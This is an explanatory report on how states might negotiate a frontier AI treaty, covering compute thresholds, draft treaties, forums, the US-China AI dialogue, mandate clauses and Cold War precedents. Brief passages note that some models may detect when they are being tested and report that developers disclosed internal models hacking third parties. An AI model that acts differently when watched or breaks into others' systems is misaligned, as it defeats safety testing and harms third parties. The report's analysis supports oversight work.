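# How to structure international negotiations on a frontier AI treaty

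## What a frontier AI treaty would settle and how treaties are made

A frontier AI treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would accept binding duties covering the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their development. As of late 2026 no states are negotiating one, though the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The Council of Europe concluded a binding AI convention in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Frontier AI treaties exist only as proposals, a few of which are drafted article by article.

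Most proposals define which models they cover by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, gives the usual reasons: more compute tends to go with more capability, and compute comes from physical chips, which governments can find and count. It also reports the standard objection that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern which may not hold. Compute therefore serves as a first filter for models that might be dangerous, and other evidence is needed to judge whether they are.

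### The duties under discussion

The duties proposed for states are to warn of incidents, give notice of large training runs, have models tested before release, limit training, allow inspections, and provide access to benefits.

An incident warning is the least demanding of these. A state would tell the other parties when an AI system had caused serious harm or come close to it. Scholefield and colleagues want countries to require companies to report such incidents domestically and to give citizens a way to do so, partly because they expect governments to respond more readily to actual harm than to forecasts. Under a training-run notice, a developer would tell its government before starting a run above a certain size, and the government would tell the other parties.

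Testing before release is more demanding, because somebody outside the company has to examine the model. British and American government institutes have already done this together for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such tests are probably not yet reliable enough to support a treaty. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a 40-expert panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025, found that developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some models may also detect when they are being tested.

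Limits on training are the most demanding obligation. States would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, or allow them only on conditions. There is little agreement on the threshold, and the proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Inspections give the other parties reason to believe that a state is keeping to the limits. Inspectors would visit data centres on a schedule, or at short notice when one party suspects another of a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows these short-notice visits, known as "challenge inspections". Access to benefits is mainly an inducement to sign. States at the front of the field would share AI technology or resources with states that have no frontier industry and therefore have less reason to join.

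### Two proposals

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published one of the more detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

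Their draft regulates training runs by size. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate in advance, and may start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have approved in writing. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden, except for uses such as medical technology. Models that already exist when the agreement takes effect may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The 10²⁴ limit is deliberately set below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit.

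Scher and colleagues would control hardware to detect forbidden training runs. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find and register these clusters. The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a violator with a cluster just under the limit would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. Linking several small clusters would shorten that time, and although the draft forbids this, inspectors might miss it. Better algorithms would also weaken the limits, since by one estimate the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which they concede is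 controversial.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to agree before the council could adopt a decision, but either could veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that staff could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other states could join the agreement without gaining a seat on the council. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a review conference every three years and a right to withdraw on twelve months' notice.

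The same limits could work without a two-member council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the If Anyone Builds It website, has the same FLOP ceilings and chip limit but gives every party one vote in a conference. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the conference elects by region. Most council decisions need only a majority, so the other members could outvote the United States and China together. It is hard to imagine either government accepting that for its largest technology companies, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will is missing even for their own version.

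Scholefield and colleagues published a milder proposal, a "conditional AI safety treaty", in March 2025. It sets no ceiling on compute, but development above a compute threshold is supervised. National AI safety institutes set the threshold and test models at intervals during training, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors examine the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies report how much compute their customers use. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the state concerned must ensure that development pauses. A large training run is therefore lawful until it fails a test, whereas the MIRI draft prohibits such a run unless an exception applies. The conditional treaty would cost industry far less, but it relies much more on model testing, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make those tests valid,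 reliable and comprehensive.

### Where the computing power is

Both proposals treat the United States and China as indispensable, and the distribution of computing power largely explains why. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers (large clusters of specialised chips), China hosted 15% and the rest of the world hosted 10%.

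These shares should be treated with caution. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, had earlier reached the same American and Chinese shares from a dataset of about 500 systems compiled from public sources. By their own estimate, it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. They believe the split between countries is still broadly representative, and it may well be, but treaty inspectors would worry most about clusters that nobody had announced. The shares also show where machines are located, which is a poor guide to who uses them because customers can rent chips remotely. The figures also go out of date quickly. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was still citing a May 2025 figure of almost three-quarters for the United States, in a study that put the year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology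 companies at some $670 billion.

A state's share of compute also doesn't measure its bargaining power very well. Chinese institutions produced 35 of the 107 notable AI models that the panel's report lists for 2025, about a third, more than twice China's share of the known compute. ASML in Europe and TSMC in East Asia each hold 80% or more of the world market for a step in making advanced chips, so a treaty that tracked new chips would need the cooperation of governments with few large clusters.

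### From preparation to entry into force

Treaty-making starts with preparation, when governments and experts work out what the problem is, which remedies are feasible and whose participation they need. The next step is a mandate, the decision that starts the negotiation and sets its subject, legal form, participants and deadline. Either a UN body or a group of interested states can issue it. During the negotiation, states work their competing positions into a single text. They may start in a core group, where a few states agree on a first version, or in the plenary, the meeting of all participating states.

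Adoption settles the treaty's wording but doesn't bind any state. A state signs to show that it intends to join, then ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature, to give its formal consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force, and so binds its parties, once it has the ratifications it requires. These last stages can be slow even with only two states. The annotations to the If Anyone Builds It draft note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on nuclear arms on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and that it didn't enter into force until 1994.

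Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general law on making treaties, contains the default rules for adopting a text. When states draw up a text outside a conference, all of them must consent to it. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. States often choose consensus, which means adopting the text without a vote because no state formally objects. A government that dislikes the text can let it pass by staying silent, but one state that objects can hold up all the others.

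If all 193 members of the United Nations took part and voted, the two-thirds rule would require 129 votes to adopt a frontier AI treaty. The UN panel, relying on a count by the UN Conference on Trade and Development, reports that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The remaining 75 or so could not adopt a treaty by themselves. Two thirds of the world's states could adopt one against the votes of the United States and China, but a treaty binds only states that consent to it, and without those two, about 90% of the known compute would lie outside it.

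### Four tests of a procedure

One can judge a procedure for making such a treaty by its speed, its legitimacy, its transparency and the verifiability of what it produces.

Speed is the time from the mandate to the day the treaty binds the states whose developers matter. The signing date is a poor measure, since START took three years after signature to enter into force. Speed is especially important for AI. According to one study that the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double five to nine times in three years. Signs of a fast procedure are a deadline in the mandate, a ratification rule that prevents a few slow states from blocking entry into force, and some means of updating thresholds without a new treaty.

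Legitimacy means that states and publics accept a procedure as fair enough for its result to deserve compliance. The best evidence of it is that states outside the core group ratify and comply without being forced to, but that can only be seen late in the process. Earlier evidence is whether those states could propose changes while the text was still open, and whether any of their changes survived. An invitation to sign a finished document is much weaker evidence. Scher and colleagues expect most states to follow an American and Chinese lead, with economic sanctions available for holdouts. The more a treaty relied on sanctions to gain members, the weaker the evidence of its legitimacy would be.

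A negotiation is transparent to the extent that states outside the room and the public can see its drafts, positions and meetings. Good signs include dated drafts in circulation, attendance lists for each meeting, and enough time between the release of a text and the decision on it for others to respond. Transparency can differ by audience. For example, delegates in a plenary may get a full account of a closed meeting while the public learns nothing about it.

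Verifiability is the degree to which parties can check compliance with an obligation at a cost and level of intrusion they accept, and it has to be assessed separately for each duty. In the MIRI draft, the chip limit is fairly easy to verify, at least at declared sites, where inspectors can count the hardware. The restrictions on research are harder to verify because checking them would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work covering thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. Model testing is also hard to verify for now, since the UN panel judges that assurance of safety rests largely on developers' goodwill. A duty is verifiable if there is something physical or documentary to observe, a named body has the right to observe it, and somebody has shown before signature that the method works. Chips with built-in controls might one day make verification less intrusive,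 but Scher and colleagues estimate that the ideal versions are two to five years away.

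## Choosing a forum and agreeing a mandate

Before states can negotiate a frontier AI treaty, they have to agree where to meet and what the negotiation is for. The choice of forum largely determines who takes part and how they reach decisions, and the mandate covers whatever the forum leaves open. In 2026 governments discussed AI in at least five forums relevant to a treaty, but none had a mandate to write one.

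### The available forums

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Power to produce a treaty | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | The two could sign a treaty, but have agreed only to exchange views | Every other state |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | It negotiates nothing; its co-chairs write a summary | None, though the General Assembly could start a negotiation | No state formally; the United States sent working-level officials |
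| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU attending | Consensus, by custom | None; it issues declarations | China and most of the world |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Each government chooses what to sign | None; its declaration is non-binding | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories, led by China | Depends on its founding agreement | It could host a negotiation if its members wished | The United States |

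The UN Global Dialogue has several times the membership of any other forum, but it has no power to draft anything. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University policy brief (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), calls it a "non-negotiating format". Governments, companies and scientists meet for two days a year to compare practices, with no new money from the UN's regular budget. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 193 member states took part, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts 163 country delegations.

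The consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A UN mandate would therefore probably have to offer technology and training from the start, or many states would see little reason to support it.

The Dialogue may not last long. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij want to use the time to prepare a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a framework with annexes that governments would negotiate. One annex would set common tests and disclosure thresholds for frontier models. The Dialogue couldn't negotiate this under its present terms, but the General Assembly could pass a resolution to start a treaty negotiation elsewhere. A resolution needs at most two thirds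 of the votes cast, so the Assembly could pass one over American or Chinese objections, though a treaty without those two countries would have little to regulate.

The G7 is small enough to move quickly, and it can bring in the companies. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers to a working lunch with the leaders at the Évian summit in June 2026. Apart from child safety, the AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of incident reports. Yet the leaders left the G7's own voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process, out of their texts, although ministers had updated it only a month earlier. From that starting point, a group without China seems unlikely to reach a treaty on frontier models.

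Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, deals with supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. After a second summit in June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. Because the Netherlands is home to ASML and Taiwan to TSMC, the group includes or has ties to the governments that a scheme for tracking new chips would most need, apart from China's. The State Department also plans a pilot with Panama that would record the provenance of chip shipments to speed them through customs. These records might one day help with verification, although the pilot is intended as a trade measure and the group favours growth over restriction.

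Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mainly from the Global South, probably the same group without China. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. It could give developing countries a stronger voice in a later negotiation, but the United States is unlikely to agree to discuss limits on American companies in a rival's organisation.

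The United States and China therefore meet on AI either bilaterally or among all UN members. Their bilateral talks went further in 2026 than most observers would have predicted in January, but the two countries didn't come close to agreeing a mandate.

### The US-China dialogue from Beijing to Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments gave different accounts of the result. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists aircraft, soybeans, rare earths and two new economic boards, but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese spokesman said the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did speak of a protocol on best practices that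 would keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

Both governments gave the subject to officials who were already negotiating over trade, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The first AI dialogue, in 2024, ran through diplomatic and scientific channels, according to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters. The trade teams meet often, which makes the new channel more stable, but using them also makes it easier to trade progress on AI safety against tariffs and chips. The talks are likely to lean towards export controls, according to the Fudan analysis.

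China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI again just before Xi's state visit to Washington. That visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first matching announcements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. Each government announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November".

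The difference in names reflects a small disagreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. China's Foreign Ministry answered that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*) but continued to write "AI".

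On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (Reuters, carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, Washington had announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session that month.

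The incident channel also seems less firm than it did in September, when both governments said they would establish it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism of uncertain scope. The public statements don't specify which incidents count, what notice a government must give, who staffs the channel or what happens after an alert, as Berkowitz and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) point out.

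Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different triggers. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggested that one would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would require grave physical damage or economic loss, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. An agent that entered a Chinese server without doing damage would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Triolo added that before the two governments could warn each other, both would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

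The last item from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. In the more general Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

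Bessent's version leaves out most of what a treaty clause would need. Human involvement could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switches the system on. He does not define "major", and his first sentence covers all military decisions while his second covers only major actions. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

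The two presidents also took opposite public positions on international rules. Trump told the APEC leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," but added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations. He seems to reject rules from an international body but might accept something he had agreed with Xi, although he hasn't said so. Beijing's readout of the Shenzhen meeting called for greater coordination on AI safety risks, and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman wants the UN to have a central role. China therefore favours a UN process more than the United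 States does, but US companies host most of the world's computing power.

### Whether the dialogue should be a negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that officials with technical expertise should use the bilateral talks to meet regularly and share how they test models and reduce risks, rather than to negotiate. They would discuss only AI assistance with cyberattacks, AI assistance with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models, and they would not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

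Proponents of a modest exchange between the United States and China cite as a precedent the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already wanted this for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate the timing and context of the announcement. They also blame mismatched delegations for the 2024 AI talks in Geneva drifting into political complaints. A modest exchange is useful when trust is low because it needs no inspectors or ratification, and neither side can accuse the other of breaking a promise.

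But the argument works only for precautions that a government would take anyway. Testing whether a model can help someone make bioweapons is probably one of these, because a dangerous model also endangers the country that builds it. Slowing down training is different. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government that thinks this way might accept a limit that also binds its rival but would refuse to adopt the same limit alone. Exchanging best practices doesn't solve that problem, since neither side promises to slow down or learns whether the other has done so.

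Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would ask for more. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he thinks the goals should include safety agreements that would limit Chinese AI development to some degree and put "modest constraints" on what American systems can do. He agrees with them that export controls should be handled elsewhere. His proposal sounds lopsided, and Beijing would surely ask why only the American constraints are described as modest. McGuire seems to expect little for now. According to VOA, he told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, and that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

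*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from before the September summit by the think tank Center for American Progress, takes a position between these two. It doesn't expect a treaty but recommends five specific results: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, a working group on slowing development, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a statement by both presidents on loss of control. The definition draws on a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, that sought to distinguish such threats from "merely technological competition". The post also asked Washington to show that any rules would bind American companies equally.

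In September, the two governments delivered the first item on this list, at least on paper. The new dialogue could become the working group, though neither government has said that it will discuss slowing development. They did not deliver the other three items. This is a fair result for a first attempt, and it suggests that the two governments can agree on procedures more easily than on definitions, which make up most of a treaty mandate.

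The case for asking more of the dialogue has grown stronger since MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their internal models hacked third parties, and the Center for American Progress suggests that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the OpenAI case. But governments can negotiate a treaty outside the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that governments could pursue regulatory cooperation separately, and this seems the better arrangement. Technical staff could speak more freely if nothing they said counted as a concession, while other officials negotiated under a mandate that specified what they could offer.

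### The clauses of a mandate

A mandate can be as short as a page. It usually has to settle five issues, and states often argue harder over these than over the first draft of the treaty.

The subject clause defines what the negotiators may discuss. A state that fears a particular duty will try to keep it out at this stage, because removing a proposal is harder once negotiations have begun. Broad wording is easier to agree on, but it postpones the dispute until the negotiation. The UN Environment Assembly's 2022 mandate for a plastics treaty covers the "full life cycle" of plastic, and governments then argued for years about whether this allowed limits on production.

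States use the clause on legal form to choose between a binding treaty and a political declaration, or to put off the choice. Putting it off brings reluctant states into the negotiations. The expert group on autonomous weapons, for instance, was instructed to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". But delegations then can't judge how much they are conceding, since wording that is harmless in a declaration may be unacceptable in a treaty.

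The mandate's participants clause lists who may negotiate, who may observe and who may only submit evidence. For most subjects, the participants are states. But the companies developing frontier AI hold much of the technical information, so a mandate for an AI treaty would need to specify how negotiators can question them without giving them a vote.

A deadline puts pressure on the parties and gives outsiders a date by which to judge them, but it works only if missing it has consequences. The mandate for the plastics treaty aimed for the end of 2024, and when governments missed that date, they scheduled more sessions. A mandate that expires unless states renew it is stricter, but any state that prefers no treaty can then wait for it to expire.

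The last item to settle is the decision rule. If negotiators don't agree on one, the default rules of the Vienna Convention apply. Delegations negotiating the plastics treaty spent much of a 2023 session in Paris disputing whether they could vote at all. It is better to settle the rule before anyone knows which proposals would win.

### The fissile material deadlock

The attempt to ban production of fissile material for weapons shows how a mandate can conceal a disagreement for decades. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a verifiable treaty to stop countries producing it for weapons. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which now has 65 members and decides everything by consensus, including its own agenda.

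Some members wanted the treaty to cover the stocks of material that states already had, while others, including most of the nuclear powers, wanted to ban only future production. In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, found a compromise that every member could accept because none had to give up its position. His mandate repeated the General Assembly's call for a ban on production and added that delegations could still raise the question of existing stocks.

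The negotiation barely started, and thirty years after Shannon's compromise there was still no treaty. The Conference convened a committee for a few weeks in 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, but couldn't agree to renew it the following year. Members then tied the subject to other demands, especially for talks on weapons in space. In 2004 the United States said it no longer believed effective verification was achievable, which undermined another part of the mandate. The Conference adopted a work programme in May 2009 that included the negotiation, but Pakistan blocked the decisions needed to carry it out, arguing that a ban that didn't cover existing stocks would lock in India's larger supply.

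The vague mandate explains only part of this, because Pakistan was also worried about the military balance with India, which no drafting could have resolved. If Shannon had insisted on a clear answer about stocks, the Conference would probably have rejected his mandate in 1995. But an open failure might have been more useful, because supporters of a ban would have known early on that they needed another forum or a different bargain. The compromise gave them a reason to keep waiting in a body where any member could block negotiations.

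The models and chips that states already possess are frontier AI's equivalent of stocks. A treaty that limited only future training would leave the United States with its existing models and about three quarters of the known computing power, and China could object much as Pakistan did. The MIRI draft addresses this by capping further training of existing models and requiring states to register the chips they already have. A mandate would have to specify whether negotiators may include such measures.

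### A sample mandate

A mandate for frontier AI might read as follows.

> States will negotiate a legally binding treaty on existing and new general-purpose AI models above a training-compute threshold that the treaty will set. The treaty will cover incident warnings, notice of training runs, testing before release, and the verification of each duty, but not export controls. It will have technical annexes that the parties can amend more quickly than the treaty itself. All UN member states may negotiate. Developers and scientific bodies may give evidence but may not vote. The negotiation will end 18 months after its first session unless states agree on a new mandate. States will seek consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting may adopt the treaty, provided that the United States and China are among them.

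Negotiators would disagree about the subject clause from its first line. If the United States insisted on the term "super intelligence", the treaty could be read as covering all AI, which is how Trump uses the term, or only systems smarter than people, which is how most researchers use it. The list omits training limits, so supporters of the MIRI draft would call the mandate too weak, while others would suspect that verification was a first step towards limits. Including existing models would be awkward for China because its developers release almost all of their models as open source, and users can keep running a copy whatever a later test finds. China would also ask why the mandate excluded export controls, which restrict its access to the hardware that the treaty would measure.

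The legal form of an agreement would divide Washington. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, and Trump has promised to prevent international rules that "control or stifle" AI. His government might accept a declaration more readily. China could then object that a declaration gives it no assurance about American companies, which was the complaint in the China Central Television post.

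The most likely dispute over participation concerns Taiwan. Limiting the talks to UN members would exclude the government with jurisdiction over TSMC, and Beijing would resist any other rule. Taiwan's separate statement on Pax Silica is a possible model for an American-led group, but China would probably not accept even that arrangement in a negotiation it had joined. Smaller states would object that a right to attend means little if others have already written the text.

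Many diplomats would consider eighteen months recklessly short for the talks, but at the pace the UN panel cites for software tasks, the length of task that leading systems can complete would double 2.5 to 4.5 times before they ended. A government that expected to catch up in that period would have a reason to delay, and the expiry clause would help it do so.

The decision rule would be the hardest term to get other states to accept. The proviso gives the United States and China a veto over a treaty that about 190 others might want, but without it neither would have much reason to start negotiating. Britain, France and Russia, which also have vetoes in the Security Council, would be the first to ask for one here.

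## Choosing the states that negotiate first

The sample mandate would let all 193 UN members negotiate, but it leaves open which of them should work on a text first. The number of states in that first group matters because governments have to bargain with each other, and a group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two states form one pair, eight form 28, twenty form 190, and 193 form 18,528.

Most states negotiate through blocs, which makes a full conference less difficult than its size suggests. But each bloc has to agree on its own position first, and its spokesman then has little room to depart from it. A unanimity requirement also makes agreement less likely as more states take part. If each state independently had a 98% chance of accepting a text, two states would both accept it 96% of the time, eight states 85% and twenty states 67%, but all 193 would accept it only 2% of the time.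 Governments copy their allies and neighbours, so a full conference would probably do better than that, though still worse than a small group.

### The case for small groups, and the replies

Most of the argument about small groups comes from climate diplomacy. *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (Victor, 2006) starts from Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that when every state must consent, an agreement can go no further than the least willing state will accept. Victor would therefore admit only the most important countries and give them strong incentives not to defect. He would also make more use of non-binding instruments and regular reviews. His later paper, *The Case for Climate Clubs*, adds that a club should be designed to take in new members over time.

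In his 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, Naím argues that the right number of countries to include, which he calls the "magic number", is the fewest that can have the greatest effect on a problem. He puts it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gases, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation. He expects the states left out to call this undemocratic, and answers that they could join later if they accept the original group's rules. This answer is weak because those states would have wanted to discuss the rules.

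Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, explains that a small group should bargain faster because it has fewer national interests to accommodate and fewer side deals to strike, and because negotiators behind closed doors have less reason to perform for an audience. GATT, the postwar trade agreement, began with 23 countries and completed five rounds of tariff cuts in its first twenty years. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, two weeks of talks among all parties failed before a few leaders met informally and wrote a short accord. McGee (2011), in *Exclusive Minilateralism*, puts the drafting group at about six countries. The full conference only took note of the accord, but it adopted the main elements a year later.

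Falkner thinks the Copenhagen group succeeded because it avoided the hardest question, how to divide emissions cuts. Early GATT members also had an easier task, because each stood to gain from lower tariffs, while climate negotiators were mostly sharing out costs. In AI, incident warnings are similarly useful to every government that receives them, so a small group might quickly agree to share them. Training limits hold back whichever country is ahead, and if the United States and China disagree about who should bear that burden, negotiating in a smaller group won't resolve the disagreement.

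According to McGee, the political scientist Robyn Eckersley made much the same objection about climate, that the largest emitters were the ones blocking agreement. She also argued that a club of emitters would exclude the states most exposed to harm, so its agreements would lack legitimacy. She considers full conferences too slow to go back to, so in *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations* (Eckersley, 2012) she proposes a small council of the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable states that would answer to the full UN climate body.

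Another reply, older than the climate debate, is that large conferences have often coped by working through smaller groups inside them. In the world trade round that began in 1986, for example, a coalition of farm exporters called the Cairns Group bargained together. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word "minilateralism" in 1992. His *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992) discusses trade rounds along with other large negotiations, including the UN conference on the law of the sea and the ozone talks. How much these groups achieve is disputed, and one scholar whom Kahler cites thought the great powers still dominated the 1986 round. But the existence of such groups makes the choice Naím offers, between twenty countries and nearly two hundred, less stark.

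### Three powers in Moscow

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is probably the best example of a small group moving quickly. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the text in Moscow in ten days and then opened it to every state.

Those ten days followed years of failure, which *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, by Kimball and Boese, traces to a Soviet proposal of May 1955. Negotiations began in 1958, after a conference of technical experts, and soon stalled over verification. The United States wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as a cover for spying. In September 1961, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspectors. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing and refused. The nuclear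 powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, and that October the Cuban missile crisis gave both superpowers a reason to ease tensions.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then offered two or three inspections, but the Americans wanted more. On 2 July 1963 he said he would accept a limited ban, much like the one he had rejected in 1961. The three powers therefore arrived in Moscow with most of the substance settled. ADST (2016), an American archive of interviews with diplomats, likewise attributes the speed of the talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation.

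Khrushchev met the Western envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, on 15 July. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, he immediately ruled out any inspections. The envoys recorded that their governments would have preferred a complete ban, and moved on. Khrushchev also agreed to drop France from the list of original signatories, on the understanding that it was important for France to join later. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and could have held up the talks.

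The meetings were small and informal. The US State Department's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* lists 24 people in the room, including the three heads of delegation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, opened by suggesting they do without a chairman or strict procedures. A drafting committee of ten worked under them. By the time of its first report, in the US State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, only one disagreement remained on the treaty's first article, over an exception for peaceful explosions.

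The negotiators resolved that disagreement with a trade. The Americans wanted both the exception and a withdrawal clause, while Gromyko wanted neither. In the US State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Harriman reports offering to give up the exception if the Soviet side accepted a withdrawal clause close to the American wording. In the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Washington advised that the Soviet wording would let a party cancel for any reason on 90 days' notice, and that senators would surely reject it.

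The three powers that negotiated the 1963 test ban treaty could settle only matters that didn't require their allies' agreement. The Soviet side also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The US State Department's *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23* shows that the Western envoys declined to commit themselves before consulting their allies, who were not at the talks. The final treaty did not include the pact.

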